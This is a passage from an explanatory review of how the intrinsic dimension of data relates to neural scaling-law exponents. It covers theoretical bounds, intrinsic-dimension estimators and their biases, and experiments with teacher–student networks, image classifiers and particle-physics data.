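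The dimension determines how many patterns exist at each level of detail. Doubling the finest frequency doubles the number of waves on a loop and quadruples it on the doughnut-shaped surface of two-object pictures. On a manifold of dimension d, it multiplies the number by 2^d. The i-th pattern therefore has a frequency of about i^(1/d), which grows very slowly when d is large. A smooth kernel must give little strength to high frequencies. If it has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues can be no larger than about 1/i^(1 + t/d), which means that

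α_K ≥ t/d.

Bahri and colleagues expect equality for kernels without special structure. Here t has the same role as 2β in the earlier formulas, so the decay of the eigenvalues combines smoothness and dimension in one number. This helps with prediction because a researcher can measure the decay directly without estimating either quantity. But it makes the role of dimension harder to test, because the step from eigenvalues to loss doesn't assume that the data lie on a manifold. Data with the same eigenvalues for some other reason would give the same exponent.

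The model also leaves out feature learning. Bahri and colleagues found that features from trained networks gave noticeably better scaling than random ones. Their derivation also assumes that the target function depends equally on all the features, which need not be true of real labels.

### What an upper bound leaves open

An upper bound on the error guarantees a minimum rate of improvement. Nakada and Imaizumi's matching lower bound shows that no method can beat the exponent 2β/(2β + d) on every problem with that smoothness and dimension. This lower bound concerns the hardest such problem, and real tasks may be much easier. Nakada and Imaizumi cite an older result that the squared error falls as about 1/D in any dimension for functions whose fine detail is weak enough in a technical sense.

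One of their experiments suggests how far a real data set can be from the worst case. They trained networks on between 100 and 500 images of handwritten digits, after adding random noise that varied in up to 100 dimensions. The exponent fell from 0.20 with no noise to 0.16 with 100 noisy dimensions. If the formula were exact, with β = 1, adding 100 dimensions would have reduced it to below 0.02. The noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sample may have been too small to resolve it. In that case the extra directions are like the thin ones of Sharma and Kaplan's pancake, which count towards the dimension but do not yet affect the exponent.

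The constants in the bounds are enormous. To approximate a function on a 20-dimensional cube with a steepness of at most 1 to within an error of 0.1, Havrilla and Liao's proof uses about 10^166 cells. Without one loose step, it would still use about 10^46, far more than Chinchilla's 7 × 10^10 parameters. The theorems therefore give no useful estimate of the loss of any model that anyone could build. They are useful for the exponent, but they do not guarantee that practical models are large enough for it to apply.

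All of these statistical theorems also assume perfect training. They describe the network with the lowest training error among all networks of a given size, which gradient descent may never find. Nakada and Imaizumi say that they set this difficulty aside. Poor optimisation could push a measured exponent below the guaranteed minimum, so such a result would not clearly refute the manifold hypothesis.

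For language models, the most serious gap is that Havrilla and Liao's theorems bound the squared error in predicting a single number, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and is trained to minimise cross-entropy. Havrilla and Liao partly extend their regression result to classification with two labels. A classifier that estimates the probability of a label to within ε can choose the less likely label only where the true probability is within ε of one half. If such inputs are rare enough, the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most an amount proportional to ε², which is also how the squared error scales.

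They argue that borderline cases are rare in natural data because most examples clearly belong to one class. This is plausible for photographs, but the next word of a sentence is often uncertain. The argument also concerns the rate of wrong choices, while scaling laws for language describe cross-entropy, for which Havrilla and Liao leave the bound to future work. Zhao and Ren's result on cross-entropy partly addresses this, but it assumes a minimum probability for every token. The assumption that examples are independent is also doubtful, since neighbouring tokens in a document are closely related.

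### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has hundreds of billions of parameters but uses only tens of billions for each token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends Havrilla and Liao's approach to this design. The exponents are again 2β/d and 2β/(2β + d), but N now counts only the parameters active for each token. The bound also gains a term that accounts for the number of ways to route tokens and grows with the logarithm of the number of experts.

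Zoubeirou a Mayaki also derives a compute exponent, which Havrilla and Liao had left open. If compute is proportional to the active parameters times the amount of data, the best split gives

α_C = β/(β + d).

With β = 1 and d = 20, the compute exponent is 0.048, so halving the error takes about two million times the compute. The best model size then grows as C^0.48 and the best amount of data as C^0.52, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. In this theory, any high-dimensional data would give a nearly equal split, so the agreement is not evidence for a particular value of d.

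The experiments depart from the bound when there are many experts. With four experts active per token, increasing the total from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the routing term in the bound grew. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to experts specialising in different inputs, which a worst-case analysis does not capture, and describes the bounds as a conservative baseline. The smoothness values inferred from the model-size and data exponents also did not agree exactly, so β in these fits is an adjustable parameter rather than a measured property of language.

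## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

To test whether α is about 4/d, researchers need a value of d that is not derived from α. They usually estimate it from the distances between data points. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so doubling r doubles the number on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The two standard estimators both infer d from this growth.

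Both estimators have to make assumptions, because intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution behind the data, and a finite set of points does not determine it. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through every point of any data set. Both estimators assume that, over the distance between close neighbours, the distribution's manifold is nearly flat and the points are evenly spread.

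### Two nearest neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. A ball of radius r₂ around the point has exactly one neighbour inside it. If the density is constant, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio μ exceeds a value m when the neighbour lies within r₂/m of the centre, and a ball of that radius has 1/m^d of the volume. Therefore

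probability that μ is greater than m = 1/m^d.

The density has dropped out, because crowding the points together shrinks r₁ and r₂ alike. If F(m) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most m, taking logarithms gives

d = −log(1 − F(m))/log m.

Suppose the median ratio in a data set is 1.15. Then F is 0.5 and d is 0.693/0.140, or about 5. If the data are five-dimensional, a quarter of the points should have ratios above 4^(1/5), which is 1.32. TwoNN uses all the ratios at once. It plots −log(1 − F) against log μ and estimates d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

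The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten, 1.035 in twenty and 1.007 in a hundred. When d is large, the first and second neighbours are almost equally far away, so a slight distortion of the distances greatly changes the estimate.

### Maximum likelihood

TwoNN builds on an older method, which Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, based on k neighbours. Let T_j be the distance to the j-th nearest. The k − 1 closer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius T_k, and it follows that log(T_k/T_j) has an average of 1/d. The estimate at that point is

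d = (k − 1)/(the sum of log(T_k/T_j) for j from 1 to k − 1).

The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed distances most likely. If a point has four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the other three are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11, and the estimate is 3/1.16, or 2.6. The estimate tends to be too high when the number of neighbours, k, is small. Levina and Bickel correct this by replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the numerator, which gives 1.7 in this example.

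An estimate from a single neighbourhood is imprecise. The variance of the corrected estimate is about d²/(k − 3), so with k = 4 neighbours its standard deviation is as large as d. With k = 20 and d = 20 it is still about 5. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all the points in the data set and over k from 10 to 20.

### Tests on data of known dimension

In tests with 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues' TwoNN method estimated 14.09 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined so that it had no edges, and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers, it gave only 6.05. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of the method.

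Sharma and Kaplan tested both estimators on cubes and on tori, which are products of circles, with 2 to 128 dimensions. They found TwoNN quite reliable up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that. On tori, however, its estimates stayed reasonably accurate even near 100 dimensions and were often slightly high, probably because the curvature of the circles brings points closer together than they would be in flat space.

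Maximum-likelihood estimates can fall well below the true intrinsic dimension. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* lists estimates of 9.2, 13.9, 18.0 and 37.2 for benchmarks with 10, 17, 24 and 70 dimensions. At d = 70, the predicted exponent 4/d is 0.057, but using the estimate of 37.2 would nearly double it to 0.108. Since 4/d is a minimum in the theory, a measured exponent between these two values would wrongly appear to contradict it.

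Correcting the bias is difficult. The DANCo method compares the data with simulated points of each possible dimension. It gives 71 for the 70-dimensional benchmark in *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025), but Facco and colleagues found that it gave only about 13 for their 20-dimensional cloud with outliers. Levina and Bickel had warned that the bias depends on how the points are distributed, so a correction that works for one distribution may fail for another.

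### Why high dimensions look lower

The main cause is a shortage of points. If 10,000 points fill a d-dimensional cube evenly, each has a cell whose sides are 1/10,000^(1/d) of the cube's width. That is 1% in two dimensions but 63% in 20, where even the nearest neighbours are far apart and the density can change considerably between them. Shrinking the 20-dimensional cells to a tenth of the cube's width would take 10^20 points. In the scaling theory, the same sparsity makes the loss fall slowly when d is large, so d is hardest to measure for the data that should have the smallest exponents.

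Curvature also makes intrinsic dimension harder to estimate. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, note that a d-dimensional manifold in p-dimensional space can bend in d(p − d) independent ways at each point. An estimator needs more neighbours to capture that shape as d grows, but a larger neighbourhood is less likely to be flat.

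Edges also bias the estimate. In a square, 19% of the area lies within 5% of the width from an edge, but in a 20-dimensional cube, 88% of the volume lies that close to a face. Part of the ball around a point near a face is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance, which lowers the estimated dimension. Levina and Bickel found this effect small compared with that of having too few points, and removing points near the edges did not help much. Facco and colleagues also attribute errors on ordinary cubes to edges, but they describe overestimates, whereas Sharma and Kaplan found underestimates.

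### Pixels or activations

Researchers can measure d from the raw data or from a network's activations. Sharma and Kaplan use activations, usually from the last hidden layer.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of layer. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. For images from a single category, the estimates in most networks rose to between 100 and 120 in the early layers, then fell steadily. For images from all categories, the estimates in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower estimates made fewer errors. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound.

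They also compared TwoNN with principal component analysis, which counts the straight axes needed to describe most of the variation. In the last hidden layer of one classifier, capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 axes, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of 18. The gap suggests that the manifold is curved, like the loop of turntable pictures.

### Neighbours, noise and length scale

The estimate also depends on the number of neighbours, k. Sharma and Kaplan found that larger values of k gave smaller estimates, but the estimates in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* mostly rise with k. Much of that rise is probably an artefact. For one set of artificial images with at most two dimensions, the estimates are 1.1, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 at k = 3, 4, 5 and 10. They grow almost exactly in proportion to (k − 2)/(k − 1), as they would if the calculation had used k − 2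 where the paper's formula has k − 1. Dividing by that factor would raise the ImageNet estimates from 26 to about 52 at k = 3 and from 43 to about 45 at k = 20, so they would fall with k as Sharma and Kaplan's do.

Using more neighbours means looking at larger distances, where real data, like Sharma and Kaplan's pancake, can seem to have fewer dimensions. Facco and colleagues reproduced this effect with 50,000 points on a plane, to which they added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. Larger samples gave higher values because their points were close enough together for the noise to matter. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

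For 1,032 handwritten 2s, the estimate plateaued at 13.4 with samples of 300 to 500 images, while the full set gave a higher value, attributed to noise. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to change the scale of the estimate. Its estimator, Gride, compares the distances to more remote neighbours, such as the second and fourth, and is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN.

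Stretching the data can hide dimensions. Multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured dimension to one, as *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains. Ansuini and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a large random brightness to each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The estimate fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the images now varied in one more way. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and the estimate rose in its early layers before falling. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that early layers remove dominant but irrelevant features such as brightness, which makes the other dimensions visible. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for dimension estimators, identifies such uneven geometry as a neglected cause of error.

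### Data made of several pieces

A data set may also consist of separate manifolds with different dimensions, such as one for each kind of object, and a single estimate may then match none of them. Suppose half of the points lie on a two-dimensional piece and half on a ten-dimensional one, and every local estimate is accurate. Averaging the estimates gives 6. Averaging their inverses and then inverting the result, as some versions of maximum likelihood do, gives 3.3. The median ratio of the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbors is 1.15, which would suggest a dimension of 5.

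The Hausdorff dimension, a standard mathematical definition, equals the dimension of the highest-dimensional piece, here 10. By the cell argument, that piece should eventually determine the scaling exponent, because its share of the loss falls most slowly. But if it contains little of the data, the other pieces may dominate the loss at every model size trained so far. A single d then describes neither the data nor the measured exponent well.

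### Estimates for image data sets

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* gives these maximum-likelihood estimates for raw images:

| Data set | Contents | k = 3 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in about 1,000 categories | 26 | 43 |

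All of these are far below the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for ImageNet. The order is plausible and is the same at both values of k. The choice of method matters more:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | 11 | 21 |
| GeoMLE, a variant that adjusts for curvature and uneven density | 25 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 11 |
| Distances along a graph of neighbours | 7 | 7 |

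TwoNN estimates a higher intrinsic dimension for the digits than for the photographs, which is hard to believe. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 7 to 96, so the predicted scaling exponent, 4/d, could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.04.

The same paper tested maximum likelihood on pictures of dogs from a generative adversarial network, a program that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. Setting some of those numbers to zero limits the dimension of the images to the number that remain. With 10,000 images and k = 20, the estimate was 11.8 for a limit of 8, which is too high. It was 27.9 for a limit of 32, about 32 for 64, and 31 for 128. The estimates may level off because the images don't use all the available dimensions, or because the method can't detect more than about 30 with this much data.

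The estimate also depends on image size. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated the dimension of MNIST with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. It reports 97 for images of 28 by 28 pixels and about 30 after shrinking them to 12 by 12. Both values are well above those in the tables, perhaps because this method examines distances much smaller than those between neighbouring images.

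### Do the estimates track the true dimension?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that estimates do not show which of two layers has the higher dimension, although estimates with a consistent bias could still rank layers or data sets correctly. Almost all standard layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so they can flatten or fold a manifold but cannot add dimensions to it. The rise that Ansuini and colleagues measured in early layers therefore cannot be a rise in the true dimension.

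Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of language models, the distances to near and more remote neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards 1 and the estimates of intrinsic dimension rise. These estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them as such a measure.

However, their theorem concerns the dimension at vanishingly small distances, while the scaling theory depends on the dimension at distances that a network of practical size can resolve. The dimension at those larger distances can rise from one layer to the next, for example when a layer suppresses brightness and exposes smaller variations. A scale-dependent estimate may therefore suit the theory better, but only if it uses the right scale. The distance between neighbours depends on how many activations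 the researcher collects, while the size of the network's cells depends on N, so the two may not match.

Sharma and Kaplan found that their estimates usually varied little once they had enough activations. This stability supports the low values more than the high ones, because a high estimate can be stable and still wrong. For the dog pictures with up to 128 dimensions, the estimate stayed between 30 and 32 for every tested k from 7 to 25, almost the same as for pictures with at most 64 dimensions. Such errors are a particular concern for language models, whose measured dimensions are well above 20.

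## Experiments on artificial tasks and image classifiers

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of photographs or text, so if α does not match 4/d, either the theory or the estimate of d may be wrong. Artificial tasks remove much of this ambiguity because the researcher decides how many inputs matter. Sharma and Kaplan ran their most thorough tests on such tasks before testing small image classifiers.

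### Random teachers

In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Sharma and Kaplan used teachers with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and fixed random weights. They set all but k of the inputs to zero, varying k from 2 to 19, and drew the others at random between −½ and ½. The students trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so they could not overfit. They learned from their teachers' exact outputs rather than from labels sampled from the teachers' probabilities, so no noise stopped the reducible loss from falling towards zero.

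The students were far smaller than their teachers. One student had two hidden layers of 25 units and about 1,200 parameters, while its teacher had more than 370,000. This matters because the teacher is also a piecewise linear ReLU network, so a student of the same size could in principle copy it exactly. The student's loss would then drop to zero instead of following a power law.

For each k, Sharma and Kaplan trained students of many sizes and obtained α by fitting a straight line to log loss against log N. For cross-entropy, they tried two, three and four hidden layers and used only the best students at each size. They then collected 12,000 activation vectors from each student's last hidden layer and estimated d from the distances between the vectors.

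For both squared error and cross-entropy, the measured d was close to 4/α over the whole range. The estimate of d rose by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest, which fits the prediction that all models in the power-law range map the data to a manifold of the same dimension.

The match is worse when the number of inputs, k, replaces the measured dimension. k grew with 1/α at a slope of 5.48 instead of 4, so the loss fell faster than it would with an exponent of 4/k. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that random teachers may be simpler functions than their number of inputs implies, or that the estimator may underestimate d.

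To test the first explanation, they looked for more complicated teachers. They varied one input at a time, measured how well a straight line fitted the output, and chose the least linear of 5,000 random teachers. With these teachers, the slope fell to 4.61 and the measured dimension nearly equalled the number of inputs. The comparison is imperfect because these teachers had at most nine inputs, and the original gap was widest for teachers with many inputs.

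The second explanation is more troublesome for the theory, because the inputs fill a cube and the estimator tends to underestimate the dimension of cubes. If the true d is higher than the estimate, the measured exponents lie above 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that errors in d might work in the theory's favour. Their results therefore support the claim that α is proportional to 1/d more firmly than they support the factor of 4.

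Bahri and colleagues used the number of inputs, from 2 to 9, as d instead of estimating it. They repeated the model-size experiment and added one for the data exponent, in which students twice as wide as their teachers trained on data sets of increasing size. Both exponents were close to 4/d, so the agreement at these low dimensions does not depend on a biased estimate of d.

### Combined teachers

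Sharma and Kaplan also tested the prediction that the largest part determines the exponent when the target is a sum of separate functions. They used vetted teachers with three and six inputs. On its own, the three-input teacher had a measured dimension of 2.98 and a 4/α of 3.3, and the six-input teacher had 5.31 and 4.9. The three-input exponent is therefore 1.21, about 10% below the supposed minimum of 4/2.98 = 1.34. Given the experiment's precision, a gap of that size is not good evidence against the theory.

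They then added the outputs of two or three teachers, each with its own inputs. When a sum included several three-input teachers, each computed a different function, so that a student could not learn one function and reuse it. The table shows the exponents that the two possible rules would give.

| Combined teacher | Total dimension | α if the total governs | α if the largest part governs |
|---|---|---|---|
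| 3 + 3 inputs | 6.0 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 3 + 3 + 3 inputs | 8.9 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 3 + 6 inputs | 8.3 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

In all three cases, the dimension measured in the students' activations was close to the total, while the exponent was close to the value for the largest part. This is probably the paper's most convincing result, because a loose tendency for harder tasks to have both a higher measured dimension and a smaller exponent could explain the first experiment but not this one.

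The same result shows that 4/d can fail badly as a forecast. For the 3 + 3 + 3 task, applying the formula to the measured dimension would have given about a third of the true exponent. Predicting it correctly required knowing that the target was a sum, which nobody knows in advance for real data.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports that the structure of the target mattered more than the input dimension, in this case for kernels modelled on convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. When the teacher was a shallow network of this kind, a deeper student learned it with far less data than the full input dimension would suggest. With a deeper teacher, the effective dimension of the teacher's second layer controlled how fast the error fell.

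### Other loss functions and the largest useful network

If the loss is the error raised to the power p, the theory predicts α = 2p/d. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training student networks on a fixed teacher with d of about 7 and varying p. The exponents they found followed the formula, which predicts 0.29 for absolute error, 0.57 for squared error and 1.14 for the fourth power.

Part of this result is nearly automatic. If the error shrinks at about the same rate everywhere, raising it to the power p multiplies the exponent by p, whatever sets that rate. The factor of 2/d is the informative part, because a piecewise-constant fit would give 1/d, but the squared-error experiments had already tested it. Switching from squared to absolute error also roughly halved the slope in Bahl and colleagues' experiments on particle collisions.

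Sharma and Kaplan's test of N_max, the largest model size at which the power law holds, is weaker still, because they took N_max to be the size at which the loss reached their arbitrary threshold of 0.006. If the reducible loss is c/N^α with α = 4/d, that size follows by algebra:

log N_max = (d/4) × log(c/0.006).

The linear relation between log N_max and d therefore mostly repeats the relation between α and d. For teachers with few inputs, even the smallest student tested was below the threshold, so finding N_max required extrapolating the fitted curve downwards.

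They also tried using the point where the measured power law broke down. They suspect it broke down because the optimizer failed or numerical precision ran out. The power law also lasted longer in deeper students, so this end point reflects training more than the data. Neither version shows where scaling would stop on a real task.

### Smoothness in kernel experiments

Kernel methods make it possible to vary smoothness and dimension separately. In a study of the data exponent, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, used one kernel to generate random target functions and another to learn them. How quickly a kernel's strength declines at high frequencies determines how smooth its functions are. Suppose that the strength falls as 1/(frequency)^T for the teacher's kernel and 1/(frequency)^S for the student's. Their formula is

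α_D = min(T − d, 2S)/d.

The proof covers training points on a regular grid. In simulations with random points on spheres of various dimensions, the measured exponents approached the proven values as the data set grew.

When the student does not limit learning, the formula becomes α_D = (T − d)/d. This is the noiseless rate 2β/d from approximation theory, with smoothness β = (T − d)/2. For a Laplace kernel, which generates rough functions, T is d + 1 and α_D is only 1/d. A Gaussian kernel generates extremely smooth functions, and a student with a Laplace kernel learns them with an exponent of 2 + 2/d, which is above 2 for every d.

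At d = 10, the two teachers give exponents of 0.1 and 2.2, so doubling the data would cut the loss by 7% in one case and by 78% in the other. These experiments confirm that d affects the exponent, but the difference between the teachers at the same d shows that d cannot predict α without β.

Spigler and colleagues also applied kernels to real images. They measured data exponents of about 0.4 for telling odd from even digits in MNIST and about 0.1 for separating two groups of classes in CIFAR-10. The exponents were nearly the same between the two kernels and between regression and classification. They estimated a dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10 from how fast the distance between neighbouring images shrank as they added more images.

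Together these numbers give a smoothness β of about 3 for the digits and 1.75 for the photographs, which are believable values. Both would exceed 150 if d were replaced by the number of pixel values. This is a good argument that intrinsic dimension is the relevant one, but it does not predict either exponent, because β is calculated from the exponents.

They did predict the exponents another way, without using d. They split the labels into the kernel's patterns and added up the part that would remain after learning the first D patterns. This gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, close to those measured.

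### A replication and a test from physics

Liu repeated the model-size experiment with students of 500 to 10,000 parameters and data meant to have 2 to 18 dimensions. The results were less clean than Sharma and Kaplan's, although Liu tried to match their design. Liu's teacher first passes its inputs through a layer of nine units, and the student receives that layer's activations as its data. The student's data therefore can't have more than nine dimensions, and every setting from 10 to 18 should give about the same exponent. This makes the results weak evidence for or against the theory.

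The collision experiments are more informative because physical laws fix the data's dimension d, so both the scaling exponents and the measured dimension can be compared with a known value. Bahl and colleagues studied 11 processes with two to five outgoing particles, which correspond to dimensions from 2 to 11. The data and compute exponents fell as the number of particles rose and depended little on which particles they were. The dimension measured in the last hidden layers of well-trained networks was also roughly correct.

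Their most detailed example has three outgoing particles, so d is 5 and the minimum exponent is 0.8. The data exponents were between 1.7 and 1.9. Treating 4/α as the dimension would give a little over 2, less than half the correct figure. The model-size exponent depended on how much data the networks had:

| Training examples | Measured α_N |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.85 |

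Only the first is below the minimum, and Bahl and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data, which made the loss level off early. The dimension was 5 in every row, so the spread is a reason to be cautious about model-size exponents from small data sets in general.

One comparison is also relevant to the prediction that architecture mainly affects the coefficient. For a process with five outgoing particles, a transformer with physical symmetries built in had about the same data exponent as a simple network, but a lower loss at every size. The transformer was harder to train on the three-particle process, where it had no clear advantage and its loss followed a less regular power law.

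### When the optimizer or the task breaks the relation

According to the theory, the optimizer should have little effect on the exponent, provided that it trains the network well. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with two methods that rescale its steps, again in teacher–student experiments. The exponent changed with the method, and the methods ranked in the same order with 1,000 inputs as with 5,000. Hestness and colleagues had found almost no such effect when they switched between two standard optimizers on text. Still, a measured exponent may partly reflect how the network was trained, especially when the optimizers differ greatly.

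*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, a task to which the theory should not apply. The network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. The inputs are a finite set with a rotational symmetry, not points on a smooth surface, so intrinsic dimension is undefined. Estimators can still return a plausible dimension, and a power law can fit the loss well enough to report. But changing the fixed number shifts the fitted exponent by as much as half, which the derivation of the power law does not predict. Plausible values of d and α therefore do not show that a task has a data manifold.

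### Small networks on CIFAR-10

For their image experiments, Sharma and Kaplan used a convolutional network from a programming tutorial because it consists of ReLUs and can be made very small. They varied only the network's width, by changing the number of channels, and trained 40 copies of each size on CIFAR-10. The measured dimension of the last hidden layer matched 4/α quite well. Liu gives their estimate of d as 16 to 18, which corresponds to an α between 0.22 and 0.25.

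The networks ranged from about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters. With an α of 0.24, that 13-fold increase cuts the loss by less than half, and many curves look like power laws over such a short range.

Overfitting is the other difficulty. The theory describes a network limited only by its size, but CIFAR-10 has just 60,000 images, and even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones. Sharma and Kaplan used the lowest loss each network reached on new images. The training loss at that point scaled similarly, which is reassuring, but they could not say how much error the gap between the two losses introduced into α.

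Liu's replication on CIFAR-10 went better than the one on artificial data. Across 20 networks with 5,400 to 115,000 parameters, the slopes for training and validation loss were both close to −4/17. Liu took the dimension of 17 from Sharma and Kaplan without measuring it again, so this confirms their exponent but not the match between exponent and dimension. That match also depends on how the dimension is measured, since estimates of the dimension of the raw CIFAR-10 images range from 7 to 96.

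Sharma and Kaplan also cite published results for more powerful networks on CIFAR-10, which include an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. The exponent is therefore about 4 divided by the dimension. This would fit the prediction that better architectures find a manifold with fewer dimensions. But the two numbers come from different papers, and Sharma and Kaplan say a clean comparison is not possible.

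The loss did not follow as clear a power law on the other data sets, which were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers), although Sharma and Kaplan used even smaller networks there to limit overfitting. A shortage of data is a less obvious explanation for the SVHN result, because that data set had about 604,000 training images.

Bahri and colleagues ran the corresponding test for the data exponent with a small convolutional network and a much larger one, a Wide ResNet. The exponents on their artificial tasks followed 4/d closely, but they describe the relation on standard image data sets as less clear. They also found that the exponent on CIFAR-10 rose with the network's width and then levelled off, so an exponent measured on a narrow network can be too small for reasons unrelated to the images.

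### Merging classes and adding noise

Bahri and colleagues changed one property of a data set at a time instead of comparing different data sets. They merged the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories. The loss depended on the number of categories, but the data exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images did change the exponent considerably.

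They conclude that the network mostly learns the manifold of the images, whatever the labels are. This supports an explanation based on the data, but it fits less well with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold contains only the features relevant to the task. On that view, sorting photographs into a few broad categories should need fewer features than sorting them into 100 classes, which would lower d and raise the exponent. The broad categories may need nearly all the same features, but the experiment did not measure d for each version, so it cannot show whether they do.

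The noise result also does not fit 4/d if d is the dimension at the smallest distances. Independent noise in every pixel, however faint, spreads the images through all 3,072 dimensions, so any amount would then reduce the exponent to about 0.001. Instead, the effect depended on the noise's strength, as one would expect if d counts only variations large enough for the network to resolve. Strong noise also obscures the images' content, which could change the exponent independently of d.

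### Natural and medical images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, a classifier needed more artificial images to learn to tell two breeds of dog apart as the upper limit on the images' intrinsic dimension rose from 16 to 128. Increasing the images' width from 16 to 256 pixels multiplied the number of pixel values by 256 but made almost no difference to how many images the classifier needed.

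Another of its experiments started with letters in various fonts and raised the dimension of the data by allowing changes of scale, position, rotation and slant, one after another. The estimated dimension rose from 1.8 to 6.1, and the number of examples needed rose in broadly the same order. The order also mostly held for CIFAR-10 images with noise added to increasing numbers of pixels.

For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error again broadly followed the estimated dimension, but some curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions suggested. The paper concludes that dimension is not the only property that matters. It compares how many examples each task needs and does not fit exponents, so its results support ranking the tasks by d but don't test whether the exponent is 4/d.

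Such a ranking can miss differences between natural and medical images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six convolutional networks on two-class tasks from four sets of natural images and seven sets of medical scans. Within each group, the loss generally increased with the dimension of the images. But the increase was steeper for the scans, and the networks did much worse on them at the same dimension and number of examples.

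Konz and Mazurowski suggest that label sharpness is part of the reason. They define it as the largest difference in label per unit of distance between two images, so it is high when similar images have different labels. A small tumour, for instance, changes the label of a breast scan but hardly changes the image. The sharpness was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the scans and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural images.

In Konz and Mazurowski's formula, the loss is at most proportional to sharpness/D^(1/d). Sharpness is therefore part of the coefficient, and making it 2.5 times as high should multiply the loss by 2.5 at every dimension. That could explain why the scans are harder, but it would only raise the curve, not make it steeper, on the logarithmic scale they use for the loss. They acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

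Their data also could not show an exponent of this size. The training sets had between 500 and 1,750 images, and at d = 20, an exponent of 1/d would lower the loss by only 6% over that range. They instead tested how the loss varies with d at a nearly constant D. They found a similar pattern with the dimension of the last hidden layer, which was usually lower than that of the images, so the results do not show which of the two dimensions belongs in the formula.

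### From small dimensions to language

The teacher–student results are good evidence that the proposed mechanism operates when d is small, the target has no special structure and the network trains well. They cannot show that it governs language models, because the experiments use a smooth set of inputs with a known number of dimensions, and it is disputed whether text has anything similar. The students also learned from their teacher's exact probabilities, whereas a language model learns from single tokens drawn from an unknown distribution.

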